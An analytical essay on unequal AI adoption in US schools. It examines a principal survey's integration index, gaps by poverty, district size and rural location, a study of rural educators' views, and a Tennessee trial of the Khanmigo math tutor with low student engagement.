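They standardized each of the seven parts, averaged them, and rescaled the result so that the average school scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The paper describes the further test for training inconsistently. In one place the test is whether the principal thought the training was effective, and in others it is whether at least a quarter of teaching staff had completed two hours.

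Most schools had little formal support for AI. Fifty-eight per cent had no written AI policy, and 76 per cent had no contract for AI tutoring. About 48 per cent encouraged students to use AI within rules, and 46 per cent discouraged it without banning it. Almost nine in ten principals said AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

Three parts of the index record how much teachers and the principal use AI, or how much use the principal expects, so the index measures more than support. A school that has thought carefully about AI and decided to discourage it would score low, as would a school that has never discussed it. The researchers also built a narrower index from policies, training and tutoring contracts, and report that their main conclusions still hold when they use it.

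Only 1.7 per cent of the principals replied. To check whether this biased the results, the researchers offered guaranteed payments to a random selection of principals, which brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the email. The gaps between schools were similar at every level of payment. But fewer than 2 per cent replied even when offered $10 or $20, so the check provides little evidence about the vast majority who never answered. The researchers also weighted the replies to match American schools on poverty, income and racial make-up, but not on rural location.

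The survey's reliance on principals' memories is another weakness. Six per cent said their teachers were using generative AI by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The 2025 figures should be more reliable because principals were recalling the recent past.

### Poverty and district size

Schools with more disadvantaged students scored 0.07 to 0.11 SD lower on the index for each SD of disadvantage. The pattern was similar whether the researchers measured disadvantage by eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches, by test scores or by local incomes. One SD of lunch eligibility is about 27 percentage points, so a school where 80 per cent of students qualify would score about 0.1 SD below one where 53 per cent do, roughly the difference between the 46th and 50th percentiles.

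This gap is small, as disadvantage explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in integration (the square of the slope when both measures are in SD, 0.11² ≈ 0.012). Most of the inequality is between schools with similar levels of poverty. The gaps between types of school were larger. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.23 to 0.33 SD below other public schools, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 SD below.

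Some conditions went with much higher integration. Schools whose principals believed AI had improved learning scored about 0.5 SD higher, and schools where enthusiastic teachers promoted AI scored about 0.2 SD higher. About 13 per cent of schools had spent federal pandemic-relief money on AI, and they scored about 0.25 SD higher. (Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* wrongly says a third of schools had used this money for AI.)

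None of these conditions explained why poorer schools lagged. If a third of rich schools and a third of poor schools have an enthusiastic teacher, those teachers raise integration equally in both groups and leave the gap unchanged. Giving every school such a teacher would raise average integration but not narrow the gap.

District size helped explain the gap. When Campos and Singleton compared schools in districts of similar size, the gap fell from about 0.11 to 0.07 SD. Also controlling for spending per pupil and administrative spending made little further difference. One likely reason size matters is that large districts can spread fixed costs across more schools. An AI course for teachers that costs $20,000 to develop would cost $500 per school in a district with 40 schools and $10,000 per school in a district with two.

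The 36 per cent figure is uncertain because the relationship between district size and integration was imprecise. A district's size can also hinder access. Gonzalez writes in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* that poor schools in Chicago have particular difficulty getting AI tools because the city's school system is so large. Gonzalez teaches in a nearby district, so this is an outside impression.

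### Are rural schools worse off?

Rural districts are often small, and rural families are poorer on average, so the survey of principals suggests that rural schools get less support for AI. This is an inference, because Campos and Singleton do not compare rural and urban schools. Other surveys do compare them, with mixed results.

| Measure | Rural | Suburban | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers using AI, fall 2023 | 16% | 21% | 17% |
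| Schools and districts with an AI policy, 2025 | 31% | 44% | 45% |
| Teachers who often use AI tools in class | 37% | 40% | 50% |
| Teachers who find AI tools relevant to their classroom | 46% | 57% | 66% |

The first row comes from RAND, a research organisation, as reported by Education Week (2024), and the second from THE Journal's *Survey* (2025). The last two come from a survey of more than 650 educators by The Learning Agency, reported in CSBA's *Survey finds AI tools not meeting most teachers’ needs*. CSBA's wording leaves it unclear whether the last row covers all teachers or only frequent users.

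The policy figures fit the inference best, because policies are part of integration and rural schools and districts were about a third less likely to have one. The other rows measure use and opinions. For example, a rural teacher may find AI tools irrelevant because nobody has shown them a good use, or because the tools suit city classrooms better.

Rural schools were not the only ones short of support for AI. In the 2023–24 school year, urban districts were the least likely to train teachers in AI, according to RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (2024). Among districts serving mostly white students, 27 per cent had trained teachers to use AI in lessons, compared with 11 per cent of districts serving mostly students of colour. The report draws on surveys of 1,020 teachers and 231 districts, so the sample for each type of district was modest.

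Teacher training on AI differed more by poverty than by location. In fall 2024, 67 per cent of low-poverty districts and 39 per cent of high-poverty ones had trained teachers on AI, according to K-12 Dive. RAND expected the gap to persist as more districts of both kinds offered training. A poor rural district's training probably has more in common with a poor city district's than with a rich rural one's.

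Training has spread quickly since then. Education Week (2025) reported that the share of teachers who had attended at least one session on AI rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in fall 2025. A year later, Rubin's *Survey* put the share with no training at four in ten. Meanwhile, teachers' use of AI has levelled off, according to Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026). Training may therefore be starting to catch up with use, although a single session counts as training in these figures.

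### What rural educators reported

Nearly a fifth of American public school students, about 10 million, attend rural schools. *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* (Michel, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 31 rural high-school educators in Arizona, Maine and North Carolina. Twenty-nine completed an online survey in August and September 2024, and six gave interviews that October and November, including two who had not taken the survey.

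The educators described places where the nearest city was an hour or two away and the school was the only high school in its county. One school's latest graduating class had 35 students. Some educators were the only science or mathematics teacher at their school, and one taught regular and honours students in the same room.

About 80 per cent of the teachers used AI, mainly for their own work. One teacher had a student who was too stressed to start a writing assignment. The teacher asked the student which changes would help, and ChatGPT made them within a couple of minutes, compared with about half an hour outside class by hand. This is casual use in Campos and Singleton's sense, since it needed no policy or training, but it helped the student straight away.

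Six survey participants mentioned problems with unreliable internet, too few devices or the cost of subscriptions. Several said many of their students had no internet or personal device at home, and one said the school had ended its laptop loan scheme. These accounts show that the first-level digital divide persists in parts of the rural United States, but not how many students it affects. The study probably missed some of the worst-connected teachers, because taking part required a reliable connection.

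Many participants wanted training. One did not expect trainers to visit: "Nobody's going to come to [my county]." After a student handed in work from ChatGPT, another wanted to teach a class about responsible AI use, but lacked the materials for a full lesson. Seventy-nine per cent of survey participants had little confidence that they could learn AI skills to improve their teaching.

### A missing opportunity or a reasoned choice?

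Some participants saw little use for AI. One had no need for it "at this time", another did not find it valuable, and a third thought its results too cluttered to be reliable for teaching. Some wanted AI kept for educators, not students. (Hosking's university article about the study, *Giving rural educators a seat at the table*, says most held this view, but the paper says only some did.) Another teacher welcomed AI's slow arrival in a small school: "It hasn't gotten to us yet. So it's not an issue yet."

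Michel and colleagues argue that refusing AI can be a deliberate choice rather than a fear of new things. They also think the delay gives rural schools time to train teachers, involve parents and learn from other schools' mistakes. There are good reasons for caution. Students in the Chinese homework study did much worse in exams after they started using AI, and several of the American teachers worried that students would use it as a shortcut.

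But declining an option is different from lacking it, and Michel and colleagues group the two together. One participant they cite as dismissing AI doubted its relevance because the school lacked technology. Another, the teacher who said nobody would come to the county to give training, was unsure how to apply AI to their subject. Neither had made an informed choice to reject AI. Several others wished for tools that chatbots could already provide. The teachers who had tried AI and found its results poor more plausibly chose not to use it.

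Reluctance is also common elsewhere. In a national survey in early 2026, 13 per cent of teachers were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching and 24 per cent were only slightly eager, according to Education Week (2026). There is little reason to treat this reluctance as a reasoned choice among rural teachers but as a training problem among urban ones.

Students can also go without AI because of a teacher's choice rather than their own, as when one participant went back to pencil and paper. Another teacher feared that colleagues who disliked AI would limit students' access and leave them at a severe disadvantage as adults. The effect may be small for students who have a good internet connection at home and parents who use AI at work, but larger for those who would encounter AI only at school.

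Local priorities can justify using AI less, but they are a weaker reason not to teach about it. Many of the schools emphasise farming and practical skills such as welding and electrical wiring, where a chatbot may add little. Hosking writes that such schools often do not yet see how AI helps prepare students for work. Michel, who grew up in rural Pennsylvania, told Hosking that staying near home is as valid a path as university, but that high schools should prepare students for both, including for AI. A school could keep chatbots out of most lessons and still show students how to check an AI answer. Students could then make their own decisions about using AI, whether they stay near home or leave.

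One test of whether a school has really chosen to decline AI is whether it would still do so with a reliable connection, good training and time to try it. The study took place in 2024, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

### The Khanmigo trial

How much students lose when a school declines AI tutoring depends on how much it would have helped them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) provides the best American evidence, from a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The county includes the city of Chattanooga, so this was not a trial of remote rural schools.

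The students were behind in mathematics and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo one click away. The exercises matched each student's results on a regular district test. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but was set up not to supply answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

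| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a year's mathematics scores | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| Average practice per assigned student | 5.7 hours | 10.8 hours | |
| Implied effect of taking part all year | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

The intention-to-treat effects in the first row include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, so the implied effects of taking part all year are larger. An effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. The second-year result is significant, but the two-year average falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between the years could be due to chance. Results from Tennessee's state test, which the researchers had also named as a main outcome, are still to come.

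No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the AI. Oreopoulos and Low compare their results with an earlier study of ordinary Khan Academy practice by Taryn Eames and colleagues. That study estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of ordinary practice would produce gains of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The second-year effect of 0.084 SD falls within this range, so there is no sign that the AI tutor added much. The tutor may still have contributed a little, because the earlier study was not a randomised trial and covered different students.

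### Why students rarely used the tutor

Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. Of 563 students in the second year, 96 per cent sent it at least one message. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were brief.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
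| Short answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | Asking for help checking an answer |
| Mathematical question or reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | Asking for a joke |

The short answers are hard to interpret because a student who replies "6 x 8" may be putting in little effort or answering exactly what Khanmigo asked.

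Teachers in Port Loko had built Gemini into the lesson, so students had to use it. In Tennessee, students had to attend the sessions and do the exercises, but they could choose whether to ask for help. For a student who has just got a fraction wrong, guessing again is quicker than noticing the confusion, putting it into words and reading a reply that contains another question.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that low engagement is the main limit on AI tutoring in this setting. The records are convincing evidence that students had little tutoring conversation, but not that more of it would have raised their scores. Among students who had mastered similar numbers of skills, those who chatted more did not score higher. In a separate experiment with one class in the same district, AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and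 uncertain.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded. The share of sessions in which students sent a message did not noticeably change. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take a more active part throughout practice, but released that version after the trial had ended.

These results also complicate Campos and Singleton's account. The Tennessee students had more support than most American schools provide, including supervised sessions, a tutor with guardrails and teachers who could follow their progress, but they seldom asked the AI for help. A school could therefore score well for its policy, training and tutoring contract while its students learned little from AI.

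The trial suggests that regular, supervised practice at each student's level may matter more for a rural school than having an AI tutor. The software cost about $15 per student per year, but Hamilton County already had the devices, the daily sessions and adults to lead groups of four to eight students. A school with one mathematics teacher for all grades would probably find those much harder to provide than the software licence.
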